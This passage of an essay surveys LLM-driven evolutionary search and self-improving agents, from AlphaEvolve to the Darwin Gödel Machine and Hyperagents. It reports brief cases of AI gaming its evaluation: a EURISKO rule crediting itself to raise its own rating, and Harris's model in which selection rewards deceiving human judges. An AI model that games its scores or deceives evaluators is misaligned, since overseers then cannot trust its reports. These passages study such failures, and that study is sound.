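2. The system draws one program from its store as the parent, and a few other good programs as inspiration.
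3. It puts these into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the person has supplied, and asks a language model for an improvement.
4. The model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent and the text that should replace it.
5. The system makes the edits, runs the new program and scores it. It can run easy tests first, so that bad programs waste little time.
6. It adds promising programs to the store and goes back to step 2.

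The rule for what to keep ranks the programs and preserves variety. It lets several groups evolve separately and saves good programs of different kinds, so that one early success doesn't take over the store. Except for the language model in steps 3 and 4, the procedure is ordinary genetic programming.

DeepMind had used the same idea on a smaller scale in FunSearch, introduced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most about 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who reviewed both systems, counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen on which AlphaEvolve did, besides matrix multiplication and some of Google's engineering problems.

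### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of smaller matrices, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but unlike Strassen's, they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known results for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

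AlphaEvolve found the list of 48 multiplications indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such lists. The researchers supplied a standard search program that uses calculus to improve its numbers step by step, and the language model rewrote it over 15 mutations. The model's changes included different starting values, random noise to help the program explore, and a penalty for values not close to a whole or half number.

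The fitness function also mattered. It rewarded a program for the smallest number of multiplications it reached and for how often it reached that number from different random starts. A program that got down to 49 in three starts out of ten therefore beat one that did so only once. Without credit for frequency, most changes would have left the score the same, and selection would have had little basis for preferring one program over another.

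Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. Some of the improvements were very small. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. Another asks for the largest possible sum of the radii of 26 circles packed into a square with sides of length 1. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.6358.

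At Google the system had several practical successes:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines, only a few lines long, recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources that would otherwise sit idle.
- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one important routine 23 percent faster on average. This shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent, so AlphaEvolve slightly speeded up the training of the kind of model it runs on.
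- Changes to code that a compiler had already optimised made one widely used calculation in language models 32 percent faster.
- A simplification to a chip circuit removed some unnecessary bits, though other design tools found the same saving independently.

These results are useful and go well beyond the beginners' exercises of earlier genetic programming. A computer can check each of them automatically, either by exact calculation or by measuring how fast something runs. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot handle problems that need manual experiments.

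Other groups soon built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. By May 2026, engineers had adapted AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes.

### How much of the gain is due to evolution?

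AlphaEvolve combines a knowledgeable model with cumulative selection, so its successes don't show which of the two was responsible for them. Novikov and colleagues tested this by switching evolution off. In that version, the language model received the same starting program every time, so the process amounted to random search with informed guesses, and no improvement could build on an earlier one.

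The full system did significantly better on both tasks tested, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. Removing the background information from the prompts also worsened the results on both tasks, and using only a small language model worsened them on matrix multiplication. This evidence suggests that selection and knowledge both contribute, but it covers only two tasks, both of which the full system was already known to do well on.

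A broader comparison gives a less favourable picture of evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and allowed each method $20 worth of language-model use on each problem. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they ran ShinkaEvolve instead and compared it with two very simple methods:

- Repeated sampling asks the model for 2,000 independent programs and keeps the best.
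- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three of those that ran without errors and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

Sequential sampling picks its three programs at random from those that ran, so neither method uses the scores to decide what to build on. These are the results on five of the nine problems:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
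|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| An uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| An autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

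Across all nine problems, sequential sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six, and repeated sampling did so on four. Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult scheduling and routing-style optimisation problems, where each method could write only 50 programs. In machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a specialised system called AIDE on six of ten tasks, but repeated sampling beat it on only two.

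Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve on each mathematical problem, so luck may have affected any single row of the table. They seem to have treated it fairly, since they adjusted its settings in its favour and one of its creators helped them run it. They also cite later work by George Tsoukalas and others, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems. That system still evolved its programs, so its success is evidence against the need for complicated machinery, not against evolution.

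The sphere problem is the clearest exception. All three low-budget methods fell far short of 592, a record people had set before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so comparing their results with its 593 is not fair. But this is also one of the two tasks on which turning evolution off made results worse.

How much cumulative selection helps depends on how often the model produces the ideas a problem requires. Suppose a good program needs three separate ideas and the model has each of them once in 100 attempts. Getting all three in the same attempt takes about a million attempts on average. If the test rewards each idea and the search keeps it, about 300 attempts are enough, so cumulative selection reduces the number of attempts by a factor of more than 3,000. If a better model has each idea one time in five, the average falls to 125 attempts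 without cumulative selection and about 15 with it, a factor of about eight.

If a problem needs 15 ideas, as many as the mutations in AlphaEvolve's matrix program, even the better model would need about 3 × 10^10 attempts without selection and about 75 with it. Better proposals therefore make selection less important for short problems, but not for long ones. This may be why repeated sampling does so well on the nine problems, especially since Gideoni and colleagues used a newer model than AlphaEvolve did.

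Much of the search also happens inside the programs. A program for packing circles may start with a rough arrangement and improve it for several minutes before returning an answer. The language model has already learned standard optimisation methods and can write them into its first attempt, so repeated sampling can benefit from cumulative improvement even though the programs don't build on one another.

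### What people still supply

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. In the uncertainty inequality, a problem from the mathematics of waves, the aim is to find a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's version of the problem described the function with four adjustable numbers, and every method improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to allow eight adjustable numbers and avoid some rounding errors, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

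Hints in the prompt also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes hints about where to put the larger circles and which optimisation software to use. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both simple methods perform slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's designers had written them to correct its particular mistakes.

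The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of AlphaEvolve's open problems and advised on how to formulate them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), they applied the system to 67 problems with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner. According to Gideoni and colleagues' summary of that study, a good formulation or a reminder of a relevant theorem could decide whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) similarly reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

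A poor test can make selection worse than useless. Gideoni and colleagues also had several systems design "scaffolds", fixed procedures for calling a language model several times to answer one question. They scored each scaffold on 90 answers to questions from a mathematics competition. Suppose 50 scaffolds are equally good and each answer has an even chance of being right. The top scorer will get about 62 percent by luck and be selected.

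Something like this seems to have happened, since the winning scaffolds scored more than ten percentage points lower on new questions, although those questions may also have been harder. All of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers gave the most promising scaffolds a longer test before choosing among them, even repeated sampling found one that still performed well on new questions.

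### How far repeated sampling can go

If independent samples from a good model can compete with evolution, it matters how quickly they succeed. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took their title from the infinite monkey theorem, which applies to language models too. A model that gives every possible text some chance will eventually write a correct answer to any problem that has one. They measured how often this happens within a practical number of attempts:

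| Model and task | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| All Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The third row was remarkable at the time, because the best system with a single attempt solved 43 percent. These models are now old and weak, but the pattern is still informative. The last row is closer to the original monkeys typing at random. The Pythia models had probably seen too little code in training, and 10,000 attempts did not make up for it.

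In the first row, Gemma solved only 7.1 percent of the problems with 10,000 attempts at each. If it had the same 0.02 percent chance of success per attempt on every problem, it would have solved about 86 percent. The problems must therefore vary widely in difficulty, with a few fairly easy ones producing most of the successes and many others almost out of reach.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how this shapes the curve. If a model has chance p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. But across a set of problems, the share left unsolved often falls much more slowly, as a power of k.

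In the simplest case, the problems' chances p of being solved in one attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^k over all of them gives 1/(k + 1), the expected fraction still unsolved after k attempts. That is one problem in ten after nine attempts and one in 100 after 99. The easy problems are solved quickly, so a growing share of those that remain have tiny chances.

More generally, suppose the share of problems with a chance below p grows like p^b when p is small. The unsolved share then falls like k^−b. If b were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve the number of unsolved problems. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both parts of this explanation on 128 mathematics problems, where the failure rate for each problem fell exponentially and the average followed a power law. A faster computer therefore allows steady progress on a varied set of problems, but it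 helps very little with a problem that the model has almost no chance of solving.

All of these figures depend on having a way to recognise a right answer. Tests can do this for programs, and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs. Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems without such a check. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when they chose an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to judge answers, accuracy improved at best from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. The model wrote a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the selection methods often failed to pick it out, so proposing better variations doesn't fully answer the monkey objection.

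### Blind changes to a trained model

It is also possible to keep the variation blind and start from something that has already learned a great deal. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with language models that had between half a billion and eight billion weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
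2. Score each copy on a set of problems.
3. Rescale the scores so that the average is 0. Better copies then have positive scores and worse copies have negative ones.
4. Multiply each copy's random numbers by its rescaled score, average the results over the 30 copies, and add a small multiple of this average to the original weights.

In symbols, the new weights are

θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N),

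where θ stands for the old weights, N is the number of copies, ε is the noise added to a copy, Z is its rescaled score, and α sets the size of the step. Unlike Weasel, the method doesn't simply keep the best copy. It moves the model towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt.

The researchers tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines some numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950, because 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared it with reinforcement learning, the usual way to improve a model from scores, which uses calculus to make successful answers more likely. These are some of the results:

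| Model | Accuracy before | Best result with reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution by blind variation beat reinforcement learning on every model tested, even though reinforcement learning was tuned separately for each model and evolution used the same settings throughout. This shows that random changes can improve a network with billions of weights, which most researchers had considered impractical. The comparison covers only one kind of arithmetic puzzle and fairly small models, so it doesn't show that evolution is generally better.

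Surprisingly, 30 copies per step were enough. Earlier work of this kind used 10,000 or more, on networks with at most a few million weights. A search that had to learn about each of a billion weights separately would make almost no progress with 30 tests per step.

Part of the likely explanation is that a small random change has about an even chance of helping, however many weights the model has. If the change is small enough, performance varies like height on a tilted plane, where half of all directions lead upwards. But the amount of useless movement grows with the number of weights. With d weights and N copies, the useless part of each step is about √(d/N) times as long as the useful part. For a billion weights and 30 copies, it is nearly 6,000 times as long.

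This sideways movement does harm only if it changes the model's performance. In a large trained network, small changes in most directions probably make almost no difference to any given task, like neutral mutations in a program. The number of copies needed then depends on the number of directions that matter, which may be far smaller than the number of weights. Averaging 30 copies also cancels some of the noise, and the method corrects its course at every step.

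Training probably also helps by giving selection differences to act on. In an untrained network of the same size, practically every copy would produce gibberish and score zero. A trained model already writes sensible arithmetic and solves a few puzzles, so some copies do better than others. Even the weakest model in the table started with a success rate slightly above zero. Selection then improved the models through blind changes alone, but only after ordinary training had made it possible for small changes to have a measurable effect.

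### A better typewriter

Long before language models, Hugh Petrie wrote about how ideas evolve and thought the comparison with a typing monkey would be fair only if the typewriter's keys held whole Elizabethan sentences and thoughts, along with the period's beliefs, morality and science. A monkey with such a typewriter might well produce a Shakespearean play, but the material it varied would already contain a great deal of knowledge.

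In 1979 William Bennett, a physicist at Yale, tried a modest version of this on a computer. He adjusted the probabilities of different letters to match ordinary language, and Shakespeare's in particular, and aimed for "To be or not to be, that is the question." His closest result began "TO DEA NOW NAT TO BE". This is nonsense, but it is much more like English than random typing is. A language model takes this idea much further by learning which words or lines of code are likely to follow everything before them.

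AlphaEvolve and its relatives can be read as vindicating variation and selection. They use the same loop as Koza's genetic programming. The model suggested changes, but only the tests could establish which of them worked. The loop has now produced mathematics that nobody knew before, such as the method with 48 multiplications, which cannot have been in the model's training data. This is a good answer to Marks's claim that evolutionary search cannot produce more information than the programmer puts in, at least if "information" includes new and correct answers.

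The other reading is that the knowledge has to come from elsewhere, and this seems the better reading for blind search. Random mutation failed to repair five bugs in 100,000 attempts, while a model that had learned from programmers could repair them in one attempt. AlphaEvolve needed about a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch, and it did better with stronger language models. On many problems, a good model without any selection between rounds did about as well as a system built around evolution. We would not expect these results if variation and selection produced most of the progress, with little depending on the source of the variation.

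Human knowledge is itself partly a product of variation and selection, as a defender of evolution could point out, since people try ideas and keep those that work. This is close to what Petrie had in mind. But people seldom try ideas at random, so human culture is not an example of blind variation either. And if we count human history as part of the search, we also have to count the thousands of years of thinking done by billions of brains.

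Evolution strategies come closest to supporting both readings. Their variation is blind, and they work at a scale that once looked hopeless, but they start from a model already trained on a large part of what people have written. They are therefore good evidence that blind variation can improve an existing intelligent system, but little evidence about whether it could have produced one.

Nobody has shown that these systems can keep making discoveries without levelling off, even with a trained model. In 2022 Lehman and colleagues knew of no algorithm that came close. Gideoni and colleagues describe the newer systems as open-ended only in a limited sense, because the systems rewrite their programs freely but people choose the problem, the test and the space of possible answers. Those choices made the most difference in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments.

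## Can a search improve its own way of searching?

Most blind searches make changes the same way throughout. Weasel retyped letters at one fixed rate, and Koza's method kept swapping random branches however large the trees grew. Under a fixed method, improvements usually become rarer because the search finds the easy ones first. A search that also improved its way of making changes might escape this slowdown, which is why hopes of open-ended growth so often depend on this idea.

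Search programs have improved their own way of searching, in a modest sense, for decades. Suppose a program looks for an unknown number by taking random steps of up to 1 in either direction and keeping those that bring it closer. When it is 0.001 away, about one step in 1,000 helps, and when it is 0.0001 away, about one in 10,000. Each further decimal place therefore takes roughly ten times as long as the last. In the 1970s the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed lengthening the steps when more than a fifth of them succeed and shortening them when fewer do. The steps then shrink along with the error, so each decimal place takes about as long as the one before.

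Rechenberg's rule adjusts only one number, though, and a person had to think of the rule. A search for ever more intelligent programs would probably have to find kinds of change that nobody had specified.

### What decides whether progress speeds up

Each improvement to a search has two opposite effects. It makes the search more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier gains, so the next one is harder to find. If the next improvement takes h times as much work, and the search has become s times as productive, then

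time for the next improvement = time for the last one × h/s.

Progress slows down if h is larger than s, keeps a steady pace if they are equal, and accelerates if h is smaller. Suppose the first improvement takes 30 days, and each one takes 20 percent more work than the one before (h = 1.2):

| How much each improvement speeds up the search | Time taken by the 20th improvement |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 958 days |
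| 10 percent | 157 days |
| 20 percent | 30 days |
| 30 percent | 7 days |

A search can therefore improve itself at every step and still slow towards a halt, as it does at 10 percent. At 30 percent, the waits shrink so fast that infinitely many improvements would fit into 390 days. That can't happen, so eventually h would have to rise or s fall.

Delays also limit the speed of self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model, with one term for the boost to research and another for rising difficulty, and adds the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. If every improvement needs three months of training before anyone can use it, each round of self-improvement takes at least three months.

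The formula also shows why one success proves little. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent cut in training time, for example, maintains the rate of progress only if the next improvement is no more than about 1 percent harder to find.

### EURISKO and the evolution of operators

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, ran into the limits of a fixed method in the 1970s. His program AM explored elementary mathematics with about 250 rules of thumb, such as examining the extreme cases of an interesting concept. It arrived at prime numbers, among other ideas, but eventually found less and less of interest. Lenat blamed the rules, which had stayed the same even as the program reached new concepts.

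Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could change its rules as well. It stored them in the same format as the concepts it worked on, so one rule could alter another. It also rated each rule by how useful it had been. In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a space-battle game. The fleet won, and another won the next year under different rules. Lenat had weeded out bad ideas along the way, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent.

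One of EURISKO's new rules soon earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable idea turned up. The fleets were tested independently in the game, but the rules' ratings were inside the program, where a rule could change them.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown gave an explanation for AM's early success that also applies to genetic programming. AM was written in Lisp, a language in which short programs correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful idea. Rules of thumb take longer programs to express, and small changes to those programs mostly produced nonsense. Searching for new rules was therefore harder than using the rules to search for mathematical ideas.

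In his 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber took a more directly evolutionary approach and proposed applying genetic programming to itself. The programs that carry out mutation and crossover would evolve too, and each would score well if the programs it produced did. Another level could evolve the programs that modify those, and so on.

Each added level of search multiplies the number of trials needed. If it takes 1,000 trial programs to tell whether an operator is any good, then comparing 1,000 operators takes a million trials, and comparing 1,000 ways of changing operators takes a billion. This problem is behind Szabo's doubt about evolving a better evolutionary program.

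### Proving that a change helps, or only testing it

Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel machine of 2003, would replace such trials with proofs. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine would contain a description of its own code, a definition of success and a program that searches for proofs. It could rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected success.

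Proving that a change is an improvement is more reliable than testing it, because a change can pass a test by luck. But such proofs are almost never available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that writes code with the help of a language model. Nobody can prove that even a seemingly useful addition, such as an extra tool for running tests, would improve the program, because its effect depends on how the model was trained.

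Their own system keeps the idea of a self-rewriting program but drops the proofs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places that system in a line of recent systems that became feasible only with powerful language models. Like evolution, these systems test changes by trying them out.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The thing that evolves in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, a program that gives a language model a task, lets it use tools such as a file editor, and feeds the results back to it. The first agent had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or replace a whole file but not part of one. Each round went as follows:

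1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

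An agent could rewrite its tools, the order of its steps and its instructions to the language model. It could not change the language model itself, the tests, the rules for the archive or the step that suggested improvements.

Agents that score well and have few working offspring are more likely to be chosen as parents. Under the researchers' formula, if neither agent has offspring, one that solves 50 percent of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20 percent. Once the better agent has nine working offspring and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

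After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had gained a tool for editing part of a file and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents. The archive had kept these versions, which a stricter search would have discarded.

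Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it disabled. The Polyglot figures here cover only the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

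The archive clearly mattered, since the search made almost no progress without it. The evidence for self-improvement is weaker. When the first agent made all the changes, so that nothing the search found could improve the search itself, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the progress therefore needed only an ordinary search with a fixed source of informed changes.

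The rest may be due to agents getting better at changing themselves. In the full system, 51 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 percent in the version where the first agent made every change. But running the full system on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while running the other version cost about $10,000. Nobody knows how far the cheaper version would have got with the same money. The researchers also leave open whether the full system would have kept improving in a longer run.

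The fixed language model also limited the search. During the Polyglot search, the agents used o3-mini for the exercises. When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the first agent instead, it scored 32.0 percent, higher than the search had reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-modification. The evolved agent scored 33.3 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the evolved code added almost nothing. The code evolved on SWE-bench helped much more with a new model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for the first agent. It also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, which was not used in its search.

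In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench used here, was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

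These faults matter less when comparing the first agent with the last, because both used the same model and faced the same tests. A more specific worry is that the model suggesting improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task. The researchers looked for signs of leaked answers in the agents' code and found none, and the gain on Polyglot supports that finding.

### Do the gains carry over, or level off?

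Several later systems try to remove one of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a task.

Getting better at coding probably makes an agent better at rewriting its own code, but getting better at other skills, such as writing poetry, doesn't. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by putting two parts into a single program. One part does the task, and the other proposes changes to both parts, including itself. The language model, the tests and the choice of parents still stayed fixed in the main experiments.

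One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. Agents practised on walking, and the final test was to get the robot's body as high as possible. These are the median scores from five runs, on tasks kept back from the search:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
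| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| First agent makes all the changes | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The starting scores of zero make the gains look larger than they are. The first agent scored zero on the papers because its answers were in the wrong format, and guessing yes or no in the right format would have scored far more. The new system's lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, and in coding it did no better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine. But it achieved these results without hand adaptation, and most of its robots learned to jump, although the obvious solution was to stand tall.

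One experiment tested whether a method of improvement learned in some subjects would work in a new one. The researchers took programs that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and had them grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that proposes changes and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The original version of that part produced a median gain of 0. The evolved version raised accuracy from 0 to 0.63, and did almost as well when the researchers transferred it without the part that does the task. It had acquired a record of past scores and a memory of what earlier changes had done, which are useful in any subject.

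This is evidence that a search can improve its own way of searching, though the starting point was very low because the initial grader again failed on format. The advantage also faded in a longer experiment, in which the researchers let all parts of the program keep changing for 200 rounds. Programs with the transferred start reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 0.64 was only 0.01 higher than the earlier 0.63, despite four times as many rounds and the freedom to keep improving the improver.

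Zhang and colleagues point out that gains get harder near the top of a scale. But any fixed set of tasks has a top, and they accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. They suggest letting the tasks evolve too, as POET did with its obstacle courses.

### A theory of programs that design their successors

If programs design their own successors, selection acts on more than each program's performance. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) adapts the mathematics of natural selection to such programs. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population can move back and forth across its fitness landscape. But a program might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree, where each program branches into its possible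 successors and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

Each program has a fixed probability of designing each possible successor. People control only a program's fitness, meaning how much computing power its successors receive. The programs do not communicate, combine their code or adjust their designs to what others are doing.

In this model, long-run success depends on the average fitness of a program's descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After ten, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 × 1.1^9, or about 7, and B's by 1.5^9, or about 38. Selection has favoured the program that produces fitter descendants, even though nobody tested for that ability. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is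 designed to exploit the same effect.

But the model does not guarantee progress. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever, because selection has no alternatives to choose from. Harris proves that fitness rises under a condition he calls η-locking, which requires every program to have at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of leaving a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself.

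Even a small chance of producing locked copies is enough for them to take over a population. Suppose 5 percent of the offspring of a program with a fitness of 2 are locked copies, and all its other descendants have a fitness of 1. The locked copies double every generation while the number of other programs stays constant, so after ten more generations the locked copies make up 98 percent of the population. Weasel's unchanged copies protected its progress in much the same way, and so did the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

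With η-locking, average fitness approaches the highest level that any line of descent can reach, if such a limit exists. Growth then levels off, and the theorem does not specify how high the limit is or how long fitness takes to approach it. If there is no limit, average fitness eventually exceeds any given level, though it may fall back at times, and a large share of the programs may still be useless at any given time. Open-ended growth in the model therefore depends on an assumption about which programs are reachable.

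Harris also considers programs judged by people who can be fooled. He assumes that fitness is the sum of real ability and success at deceiving the judges, and that programs pass on the two independently. Under η-locking, with a limit on fitness, selection then pushes both to their maximum. He suggests using automatic tests instead, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but not for exploiting flaws in the tests.

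### Feedback in AI research

The largest effort to improve AI with the help of AI is ordinary research at AI companies, where language models now write much of the code. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. Their condition, which resembles the comparison of h and s, is that a 1 percent improvement in AI methods must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

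They measure AI ability on an index compiled by Epoch AI. By their rough estimate, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has made it about 9 percent more productive. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but has been getting stronger, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

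Even if the feedback passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no computing power, the other would need as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double.

If AI research kept accelerating, that would support Chalmers's expectation that capable systems can design better ones. It would be only indirect evidence about blind search, because people and language models choose most of the changes for a reason.
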